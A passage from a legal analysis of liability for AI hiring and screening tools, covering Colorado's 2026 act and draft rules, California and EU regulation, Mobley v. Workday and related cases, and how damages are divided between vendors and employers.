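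Section 1703 requires deployers to keep records of their compliance for at least three years after each decision. These records may include the version of the tool they used, which would help an applicant's lawyer identify the model that scored her. The section does not specifically require employers to record selection rates by race or sex.

Section 1705 lets the applicant correct inaccurate personal data, such as dates of employment that the software misread, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must offer if doing so is commercially reasonable. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the tool rejected 110 applicants. An employer that bought it to avoid reading their applications might argue that reviewing all 110 would defeat the purpose, though probably only some would ask for a review.

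The act defines this review more strictly than most employers would. The reviewer must have relevant training and the authority to change the decision, and must look at the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, so this right depends on the vendor's documents too. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people often followed biased recommendations even when they could read all the résumés. A reviewer who meets the legal definition may therefore still follow a biased recommendation, though training may make this less likely.

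California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, give employers a different reason to ask vendors for evidence. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants the exemption therefore needs test results, whereas in Colorado it can use a document without any to comply. However, California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and to tools that substantially replace human decision-making.

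### Colorado's unfinished rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and applicants' rights by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

The argument is partly about which tools the act covers. A tool must "materially influence" the decision, and the revised draft presumes that it does if the decision-maker saw its output about the applicant and the outcome was consistent with that output. The employer can rebut this, for example by showing that its recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information. An employer in New York can exempt itself by giving the score no more weight than an interview, while one in Colorado would have to produce evidence that the other factors mattered much more.

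Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger it. That is true, but the employer, unlike the applicant, has the records that could show what the recruiter did.

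The Chamber also opposes a rule requiring deployers to name their data sources, including data brokers, schools and former employers. It argues that the act's reference to "types, categories, and sources" requires only categories. This reading is hard to accept, because the act lists sources separately. The Chamber has a stronger objection to the draft's presumption that a deployer knows where its vendor got information, and even where a data broker got it. The act itself excuses deployers that did not receive this information from the developer. The presumption might push employers to demand better records from vendors, but a small employer may have no way to get them.

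Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer told the hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The August notice had given an example of how this could happen. If a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result, the act does not make clear which of them must send the explanation, so each could leave it to the other.

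Business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

Enforcement may be light. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. New York's experience suggests that this level of enforcement will catch few employers that fail to disclose their tools, since applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know about. The new act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves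 claims under existing discrimination law in place, with its own rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers.

In April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would file that request, or an amended complaint, within 28 days of a new law or new rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described xAI's lawsuit as continuing in October and enforcement as still suspended. It is unclear how far an order about the old act protects companies under the new one. The repeal removed the duty to prevent discrimination, but the new act still makes companies disclose information, so xAI could try to keep its compelled-speech claim.

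### Instructions for use in the EU

The EU AI Act also relies on documents, but requires more work from both the company that writes them and the one that receives them. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, to supply instructions for use that are clear to deployers. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs for particular groups of people. They must explain how to interpret the output, which human oversight measures to use, and what maintenance the system needs.

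A provider cannot fill in this document honestly without testing the system, and other articles of the Act require it to test the system and manage its risks. This largely removes the advantage that Colorado's wording gives a developer that does not test. The phrase "where appropriate" still leaves room for argument over which groups a provider must report on.

Article 26 requires an employer deploying the system to follow the instructions, use them to monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

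If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must also inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Colorado's new act contains no such duty. An employer there that discovers a disparity need not report it, and the vendor may go on sending the same reassuring document to its other customers.

The European arrangement has its own weakness, because the employer's monitoring depends on the quality of the vendor's instructions. If the vendor does not tell customers to calculate selection rates at their own cut-offs, an employer that raises its cut-off could follow the instructions and still miss the resulting fall in the impact ratio. The vendor cannot report that ratio in advance, but it can explain how to calculate it.

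These duties don't apply to hiring tools yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. Evidence of how employers respond to the instructions is therefore at least a year away.

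### Whether deployers use the documents

Few studies show what organisations do with documentation about the AI they buy. The Colorado attorney general's office asked the public what information deployers were most likely to read, which suggests it did not know.

American health care has come closest to a trial of mandatory disclosure. A federal rule issued in December 2023 required developers of certified health record software, from January 2025, to describe the predictive tools they supply with it. The rule lists 31 items, including the tool's intended use, its training data, and how the developer tested it for validity and fairness. The software must also show when certain items are missing, such as results from testing on outside data. Colorado's question about developers that ran no tests points towards a similar requirement. In December 2025, the office that issued the federal rule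 proposed removing its disclosure requirement as part of a wider reduction in rules for health software.

The hospital survey by Chang and colleagues dates from 2024, so it cannot show whether the documents changed anything, but it does suggest which hospitals are able to use them. Independent hospitals tested their models much less than hospitals in larger systems did. They may need the developer's figures more, but they may also have nobody who can judge whether a fairness test on another hospital's patients applies to their own. If so, a longer document will mostly help the hospitals that were already testing more.

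Even a simple warning can have no effect. Rite Aid's stores uploaded blurry photographs despite such a warning from a vendor. This is one badly run programme, and more careful companies may take such warnings seriously. A better document would not have helped Rite Aid much, but a duty to follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the results, like the one in Article 26, would have applied directly to what its stores were doing.

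## When a vendor answers for its customers' hiring decisions

Colorado's attorney general can act against a vendor that leaves a known risk out of its documents, but that does little for an applicant whom the tool has already rejected and who needs a claim over the rejection itself. The employer is the obvious party to sue, because US employment law binds employers. The applicant can sue the vendor under the same law only if the vendor fits a category that the statutes name.

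Three federal statutes cover most of these claims: Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The main test of whether they reach a vendor is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday. Mobley argued that Workday could count as any of three things:

- an employment agency, which finds workers for employers
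- an agent, since all three statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents
- an indirect employer, which interferes with someone's access to a job at another company.

### The rulings in *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday's software collects applications for employers and can compare them with the job. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job with the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

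Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. She found that it did not support any of the three theories but let him amend it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She accepted the agency theory in her ruling on the amended complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

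Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Appeals courts elsewhere had already treated outside companies as agents on similar grounds. One had held a benefits administrator liable under Title VII for running a retirement plan that paid women less. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently, since that would have let the administrator escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

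She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday screened applicants rather than finding them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied. She did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

To show why the law should reach vendors, Judge Lin described one that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. The employers would not intend to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law reached the vendor. The example is persuasive, but Lin dismissed Mobley's own intentional-discrimination claims in the same order because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to disadvantage anyone. His disparate-impact claims survived. An employer can be liable for disparate impact even if it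 doesn't know about a tool's bias, so an applicant could still sue the employer.

Judge Lin also found it plausible that the tools caused a disparity, partly because Mobley had been rejected so often. She compared his record to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him, which seems generous because his applications all rest on the same work history. The significance of the rejections also depends on how often qualified applicants get interviews. If each application had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to an interview, 100 failures in a row would happen about once in 38,000 times. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would happen 37 per cent of the time. The allegation was enough to start a lawsuit, but proving the claim requires data on other applicants.

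In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and whose applications its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Workday must then have passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. The standard at this stage is lenient, and the only immediate effect was that potential members would receive notice of the case.

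This order is also the source of the often-repeated figure of 1.1 billion applications. Workday told the court that this many applications "were rejected" using its software during the period. Judge Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the collective. The figure counts applications, not people, and does not exclude applicants under 40 or employers that had switched the AI off. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay for the Stanford Law Review Online, instead describes the collective as aggregating about 1.1 billion "processed" applications. By November 2026, slightly more than 15,000 people had joined.

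Several rulings in 2026 expanded the case or allowed it to continue. In March, Judge Lin held that the ADEA protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, Workday had argued that Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law showed it did not cover them, but Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

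On 22 June Judge Lin let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) proceed, even for applicants who live in other states. Workday did not dispute that it designed and ran its tools from its Californian headquarters, HR Dive reported. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes the part of the ruling that matters most to other vendors, in which she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. California's Supreme Court had held in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the act regulates. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

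The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed those classes on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, and she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday is its customers' agent. Workday says the claims are false.

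### How an employer controls a tool it cannot inspect

Chang sets out a fuller legal basis for the agency theory. Title VII does not define "agent", and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning generally keeps it. Chang takes that meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that American courts often follow. It has four requirements, which Chang applies to hiring software:

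1. The employer agrees that the vendor should act for it, by signing the contract and uploading its job postings.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf, because the screening serves the employer's hiring.
3. The vendor is subject to the employer's control.
4. The vendor agrees to act, or simply does the work.

In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and in January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that neither change weakens the theory much, since the word "agent" is still in the statute. This is convincing, because Judge Lin relied on the statutes' wording and on earlier appeals court decisions when she accepted the theory.

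The third requirement is harder to satisfy. A principal normally tells its agent what to do and checks the work, but an employer cannot see how the vendor's model scores people. If the employer cannot direct the scoring, the vendor looks more like an independent business selling a service.

Chang answers that the law requires only a right to control, even if the employer never uses it. Under the Restatement, someone can also be an agent while exercising professional judgement that the principal has no right to direct, as a lawyer does for a client. Employers delegate only the moment-to-moment screening and keep the power to end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and override individual decisions.

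Some of these powers are better evidence of control than others. The power to end a contract is weak evidence because any customer has it, including an email provider's customers, and Judge Lin said that an email provider would not be an agent. An employer that overrides a score is controlling its own decision more than the vendor's work. The power to audit may not exist in practice, as New York's auditors found when vendors refused them data.

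The ability to reconfigure the tool is the best evidence of control, because under the Restatement a principal is expected to be able to give instructions during the work. In the résumé example, an employer that can edit the prompt is instructing the tool in much this way. An employer that can only turn the score on or off has far less control, but that may still be enough for agency. A federal appeals court that Chang cites described the control needed as "minimal", well below what makes someone an employee.

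But an employer's control can also weaken the case against the vendor. The more closely the employer dictates the criteria, the more the software resembles a spreadsheet that simply applies them. An applicant who relies on Chang's argument must therefore show that the employer had some control over the tool, but not so much that the vendor contributed nothing to the decision. Workday's defense has a similar problem, because stressing that each customer chooses and configures the features makes its software look like a mere tool but also helps establish the control a principal must have over an agent.

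The Restatement also defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first in the matters it handles. A vendor that screens applicants for thousands of competing employers fits this definition poorly, and Chang's four requirements do not include a fiduciary duty.

Judge Lin avoided most of these problems by asking the simpler question of whether the employer had delegated one of its traditional functions. She treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold it liable. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had refused to make individual supervisors liable as agents, partly because employers already control their supervisors and will correct them. She reasoned that employers lack that control over Workday. Her test suits software better than the Restatement does, but the Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled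 on whether it applies to outside companies.

### Taking part in a decision or supplying a tool

The delegation test depends largely on what the software contributes to the decision. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and excludes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because it has no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software was different because it allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

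Chang turns this into a scale of "decisional weight". A vendor whose software rejects people before any human sees them is an agent, and one that supplies a searchable database without scores is not. Vendors whose software makes recommendations fall in between. Chang would treat such a vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not if recruiters treat them as one input among several.

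This would make the same vendor an agent for an employer that never reads applications scoring below 70, and so has delegated the decision, but not for one that reads every application and glances at the score. New York's audit law has a similar problem, but it is worse for vendors here, because recruiters' habits that they never see could make them liable.

Chang tries to avoid this by arguing that liability follows the whole product line, citing a July 2025 order in which Judge Lin extended the age collective to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. But the order settled who could be included at the notice stage, and Lin left whether the algorithms differed for later, so it gives little support for treating every customer's use of a product alike.

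Workday relied on these differences in its November filings. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. The three features at issue come from two companies that trained them on different data. One rates how well a résumé matches a job posting, another does much the same for whole applications, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.

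Most awkwardly for the plaintiffs, Workday says their own declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers they applied to that used one of these features and the almost 500 that did not. If the AI were the main reason for their failures, they should have done better with the employers that did not use it. But most applications fail anyway, so such a crude comparison could easily miss a moderate bias. The comparison does more damage to the idea that Workday's AI explains the long runs of rejections than to the disparate-impact claim.

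Workday has also maintained that its AI cannot reject anyone without some involvement from the employer. Chang states as fact that the software rejects applicants before a person reviews them, but this is still an allegation. Judge Lin has said that the claim does not depend on whether that is true. Workday's skills-matching feature labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In her view, a "low" rating passed to the employer could count as a denied recommendation.

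In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people given heavily biased recommendations mostly followed them, which suggests that she was right not to require automatic rejection. A lawsuit would need similar evidence about real recruiters. Chang suggests using vendors' marketing claims about the time their products save, or figures showing that an employer never interviews anyone below a certain score.

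Chang expects vendors to object that agency liability would cripple their industry, and replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades. Vendors and employers can also divide the cost by contract. The comparison with staffing agencies is imperfect, because one flaw in a vendor's model can affect applicants to thousands of employers at once. That makes the potential bill much larger, but also gives the vendor a good reason to look for the flaw.

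Employers will still be liable for their own hiring if the agency theory succeeds. Fellows expects them to remain targets and advises them to consider periodic tests for adverse impact (*The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026). Some applicants still sue only the employer, as in *Harper v. Sirius XM*, a proposed class action alleging that an AI tool for tracking applicants perpetuated racial bias (Smith, Gambrell & Russell, *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*).

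### Credit reports, tenant screening and California's regulations

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, the plaintiffs say that Eightfold, which sells AI for assessing candidates, compiled hidden dossiers on applicants. They argue that this makes it a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells background checks. They rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Their case does not depend on who made the hiring decision.

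The federal act requires such an agency to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files on request and investigate information they dispute. The act also requires the employer to get the applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

Chang thinks the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations, so it would be harder to argue that it is the employer's agent. They may also have wanted to avoid proving a disparity, since the act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proof of financial loss. The hard part is showing that a score is a consumer report, especially if the vendor only processes what the applicant sent to the employer. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that hiring scores could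 qualify, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

Even a complete victory would do little about bias. An applicant could correct a wrong date in her file, but an accurate file can still produce a biased score. The act does not require anyone to compare scores by race or sex.

Courts have gone further in housing cases than in hiring cases. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable on grounds that include race and disability, and the ban is not limited to landlords. Tenants can therefore sue a screening company without proving that it was the landlord's agent.

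In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, a mother wanted her disabled son to move in with her. CoreLogic's software flagged the son to the landlord as having a disqualifying criminal record, based on a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. A federal judge let the discrimination claims go to trial but ruled for CoreLogic on them in 2023. The landlord had chosen which kinds of record to screen for, and the judge held that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had made the decision. She also found that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by making it too hard for the mother to obtain her son's file.

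*Louis v. SafeRent* involved the same screening company under a new name, but a different product, which scored applicants using SafeRent's own formula. Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher would have covered most of her rent, failed the screening, and the management company told her that it could not override the result. The plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, and so put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

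After a judge let part of the case proceed, SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score. The court approved the settlement in November 2024.

The two results fit Judge Lin's distinction. CoreLogic won where the landlord had chosen the criteria, and SafeRent paid to settle where the vendor's own formula produced the score. But a settlement does not establish who was right, and one trial ruling does not bind other courts. *CoreLogic* is perhaps the more useful warning for Mobley, because a claim that seemed plausible before trial failed once the judge heard how the landlord used the tool.

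California has written the delegation test into its employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025 and are separate from the state's privacy rules on automated decisions. Under the employment regulations, a company can be an agent if it takes on "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", even indirectly or through software. The definition does not require the employer to control the agent, so an applicant in California does not face the problem Chang struggles with.

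California's regulators, Judge Lin and the plaintiffs' lawyers agree on the theory, but they hardly arrived at it independently. The regulators finalised their definition after Lin's July 2024 order, and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint for Lin after she had issued it. Chang sees the agreement as strong evidence that the theory is sound, but that reasoning depends on the three being independent.

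The regulations leave employers liable for discrimination and require them to keep data from automated decisions for four years. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives both employers and vendors a reason to test.

| Route | Why the vendor is responsible | What stays with the employer or landlord | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
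| Federal employment law | It performs a hiring function for the employer | Liability for its own hiring | *Mobley*: no decision on the merits |
| California employment law | As above, with a definition of "agent" that omits control | Liability and record-keeping | *Mobley*: claims proceeding |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | It compiles reports on applicants | Permission, and a copy of the report before rejection | *Kistler*: filed January 2026 |
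| Fair Housing Act | It helps make a home unavailable | Liability for its own refusals | CoreLogic won on discrimination at trial; SafeRent settled |

### A pattern that no single employer can see

The practical case for suing vendors is that some harm is invisible to any one employer. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, a good candidate who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same tool and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is 20 per cent. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

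The combined figures of many customers can also reveal a shared bias that one small employer would usually miss.

Applicants cannot see the pattern either. In *Mobley*, they did not know which employers had turned on the AI, and Workday objected to showing them its customer list, saying this could harm its customers and its competitive position. HR Dive reported that Judge Lin instead had Workday give a list of employers to an outside administrator. The administrator could then check where each person had applied.

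The vendor is the obvious source of information, but it may not have investigated, or it may be able to keep its findings secret. Workday told the court in 2025 that its contracts barred it from applicants' confidential data except under a court order. Judge Lin thought this exception would probably let Workday identify people for the notices, and that graduation years could be used to estimate missing ages.

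A year later the plaintiffs wanted the applicant data as evidence, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce it. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, she did not think the exception gave Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to get it from its customers on demand.

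She also let Workday withhold its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tested for bias, but she held that this did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore reassure customers that it tests its product while keeping the results from the people it may have harmed. To use good results in its defence, it would probably have to disclose them.

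The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies for the applicant data, and some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. The data they did obtain contained no ages, according to Workday's November filings. Their expert therefore did not analyse age, although more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

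## Dividing damages and shifting them by contract

If an applicant wins a discrimination case against both the vendor and the employer, how much she collects depends on how the law divides the award, whether both companies can pay, and sometimes a contract between them that she has never seen.

Under relative fault, each company is liable in proportion to its blame. Joint and several liability lets the applicant collect the whole award from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share. This protects the applicant if one company runs out of money, but a company that was only slightly to blame may have to pay the whole award.

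### Colorado's section 1707

Colorado's 2024 act had no rule for dividing liability, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. Section 1707 of the 2026 act adds one for decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers discrimination claims under state law where a tool materially influenced the decision. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" on such a claim, and the court must divide liability between them according to their relative fault for the violation.

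This may not settle whether an applicant can sue the vendor at all under Colorado law, because the act also creates no new private right to sue, and Krieg DeVault, another law firm, describes the fault rule as an overlay on existing discrimination law. A vendor could therefore argue that the applicant must first show that the older statutes cover it, as in *Mobley*. The applicant could reply that this reading gives the act's words about developers very little effect.

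Although the section's heading is "no joint and several liability", its text makes an exception for such liability "to the extent permitted under existing law". Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* sets out the state's general rule, under which each defendant pays only for its own percentage of fault unless the defendants deliberately conspired. That rule applies to cases about death or "injury to person or property", and it is not clear that a lost job is either. If courts decide that discrimination claims fall outside the rule, an applicant could still argue for joint and several liability.

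If the general rule does apply, a defendant can also blame a company that the applicant has not sued. If she sues only the employer, the employer normally has 90 days to name the vendor as partly at fault. If the jury then puts 70 per cent of the fault on the vendor, the employer owes only 30 per cent of the damages, and she must bring a second case against the vendor for the rest. The first jury's finding does not bind the vendor, so a second jury could put most of the fault back on the employer, which has already paid its share. She therefore has a strong reason to sue both companies at once, and section 1706 preserves her right to do so.

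Under the same rule, jurors may not learn how dividing fault among the defendants will affect what the applicant collects. They could assign 70 per cent to a nearly bankrupt vendor without being told that the applicant may bear the loss. This makes it harder for jurors to choose percentages with the result in mind, as the study by Best and Donohue suggests some do.

A vendor owes nothing under section 1707 if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. Any one item on this list seems enough to remove this protection. Suppose the vendor's contract forbids employers to reject applicants on the score alone, but its software has a default cut-off that does so. The vendor would seem to lose the protection because it configured the use. An advertisement promising that recruiters will never have to read a weak application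 again could have the same effect.

Oddly, a vendor appears to keep this protection even if it never sent its customers the required documents. An employer might misuse the tool because nobody told it what the tool was for, and the applicant still could not use section 1707 to make the vendor pay part of her damages.

In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no right to make unions that shared the blame pay part of the award. An employer that loses a federal case over a vendor's tool may therefore be able to recover money from the vendor only through their contract.

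### One award under different rules

Suppose the applicant wins $1,000,000, an unusually large award for one person but a convenient figure. The court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the vendor, which never tested the tool, and 30 per cent on the employer, which ignored its own selection rates. The vendor can pay only $200,000. The last two rows of the table add an indemnity, a contract term that makes the employer cover the vendor's liability as well as its own:

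| Rule | Vendor pays | Employer pays | Applicant collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its share | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each owes its share, with an indemnity | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with an indemnity | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

When each company owes only its share, the vendor owes $700,000 but pays only $200,000. The applicant, who did nothing wrong and did not choose the vendor, loses the other $500,000. Joint and several liability moves that loss to the employer, which then pays 80 per cent of the award although it bears 30 per cent of the fault. The employer can claim the extra $500,000 from the vendor, but that claim is worth little.

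That seems harsh on the employer, but unlike the applicant, it could have asked for the vendor's accounts or proof of insurance before signing. Joint and several liability gives employers a reason to ask. The rule can also help employers, because the vendor would have to pay the rest if the employer were the one without money.

The indemnity leaves the vendor paying nothing for a violation that was mostly its fault. Section 1707 voids such a term, but the effect depends on the vendor's finances. If the vendor can pay its full share, voiding the indemnity shifts $700,000 of liability from the employer back to the vendor, and the applicant collects full damages either way.

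With the nearly insolvent vendor, and each company owing only its share, the result is less comfortable. Voiding the indemnity saves the employer $700,000 and costs the vendor $200,000, but it also costs the applicant $500,000. The indemnity had been acting as a guarantee from the company with money. (This assumes that it obliges the employer to pay claims on the vendor's behalf. If it only reimburses what the vendor has already paid, it may do much less for her.)

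The ban is still defensible, because a vendor whose customers cover all its losses has little financial reason to test. But if each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, the ban leaves applicants unable to collect the share owed by a vendor without assets. Joint and several liability would fix that, as would requiring vendors to carry insurance.

### Limits of the indemnity ban

The ban also stops an employer from making the vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination. A vendor may still promise to cover losses that the vendor caused, and a careful employer would want this kind of indemnity.

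Colorado's ban on shifting damages by contract applies only to damages under state anti-discrimination law. It does not void a term that shifts damages under Title VII, so if an applicant wins under both laws, the developer and deployer may argue about which statute the award rests on.

Another exception lets a vendor that supplied the required documents make the employer cover claims from uses the vendor did not intend or contract for. The vendor would owe the applicant nothing under section 1707 in that case anyway, so the indemnity would mainly help with the vendor's legal costs and claims under other laws.

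Legal costs are a separate problem, because the act voids promises to "defend" as well as promises to pay. A company needs its lawyers from the start of a case, before the court has divided fault, and many cases settle without a court ever dividing it. If the vendor promised to pay the employer's lawyers and the case settles after they have charged $150,000, it is hard to know how much of the promise was void, because nobody has established whose acts caused the claim.

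Colorado's builders already have a similar problem. State law voids contract terms that make one construction company pay for another's negligence. The legislature adopted this ban after finding that construction businesses were using contracts to escape the cost of their own negligence. *Defend Now, Allocate Later?* (McLain, 2026) describes the tension between the ban and the older rule that a duty to defend begins before anyone knows who is liable.

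The construction law also voids terms that make one company buy insurance for harm that another company caused. Section 1707 has no such provision, and it expressly leaves everyone free to obtain insurance and claim on it. A vendor could try to avoid the ban by requiring each customer to add the vendor to the customer's policy. A court might strike that down too, since the ban covers any term that "has the effect" of an indemnity.

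### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes nearly the opposite approach to unpaid shares. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The rejected applicant cannot claim under it, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

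Suppose a vendor sells a hospital a diagnostic tool built on another company's model. The tool misses a patient's tumour, and the harm comes to €1,000,000. Software counts as a product even if the hospital only uses it through the cloud, so the patient can claim against the vendor without proving carelessness. She must still prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

She can also claim against the model's developer if a defect in the model made the tool defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the tool's design or the vendor's instructions, so the two companies may well argue about whether the model or the prompt caused the defect. If both are liable, each can owe the patient the full amount. If the vendor has only €200,000, the developer pays the other €800,000. A company that pays may seek reimbursement from the others under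 national law.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which exempts some model developers. A vendor that builds such a developer's model into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

The hospital is usually outside the directive as well, unless it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it develops the tool for its own use or substantially modifies it. Otherwise its liability depends on national law, such as the law on medical negligence. Joint and several liability under the directive therefore applies more among suppliers than between developers and deployers.

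The directive still affects the deployer's share, because the vendor's liability to the patient stays the same even when someone else contributed to the harm. If the hospital's staff were 30 per cent at fault, the vendor owes the patient the full €1,000,000 and has to pursue the hospital for €300,000.

The EU also gives suppliers less protection when customers use a product in unplanned ways. Colorado's test is what the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. Under the directive, a court considers reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some predictable misuse. A supplier also cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings. If busy radiologists will predictably skip a second reading that the instructions require, the vendor has to anticipate this.

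No contract can limit what a supplier owes the injured person, but suppliers have more freedom in contracts with each other. A software company that counts as small under EU rules (fewer than 50 staff, with a limit on turnover or assets) can get a larger manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement for a defective component. The injured person is still compensated, and the manufacturer bears the loss. The directive does not settle whether a large model developer could negotiate the same protection.

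#### Evidence and national laws

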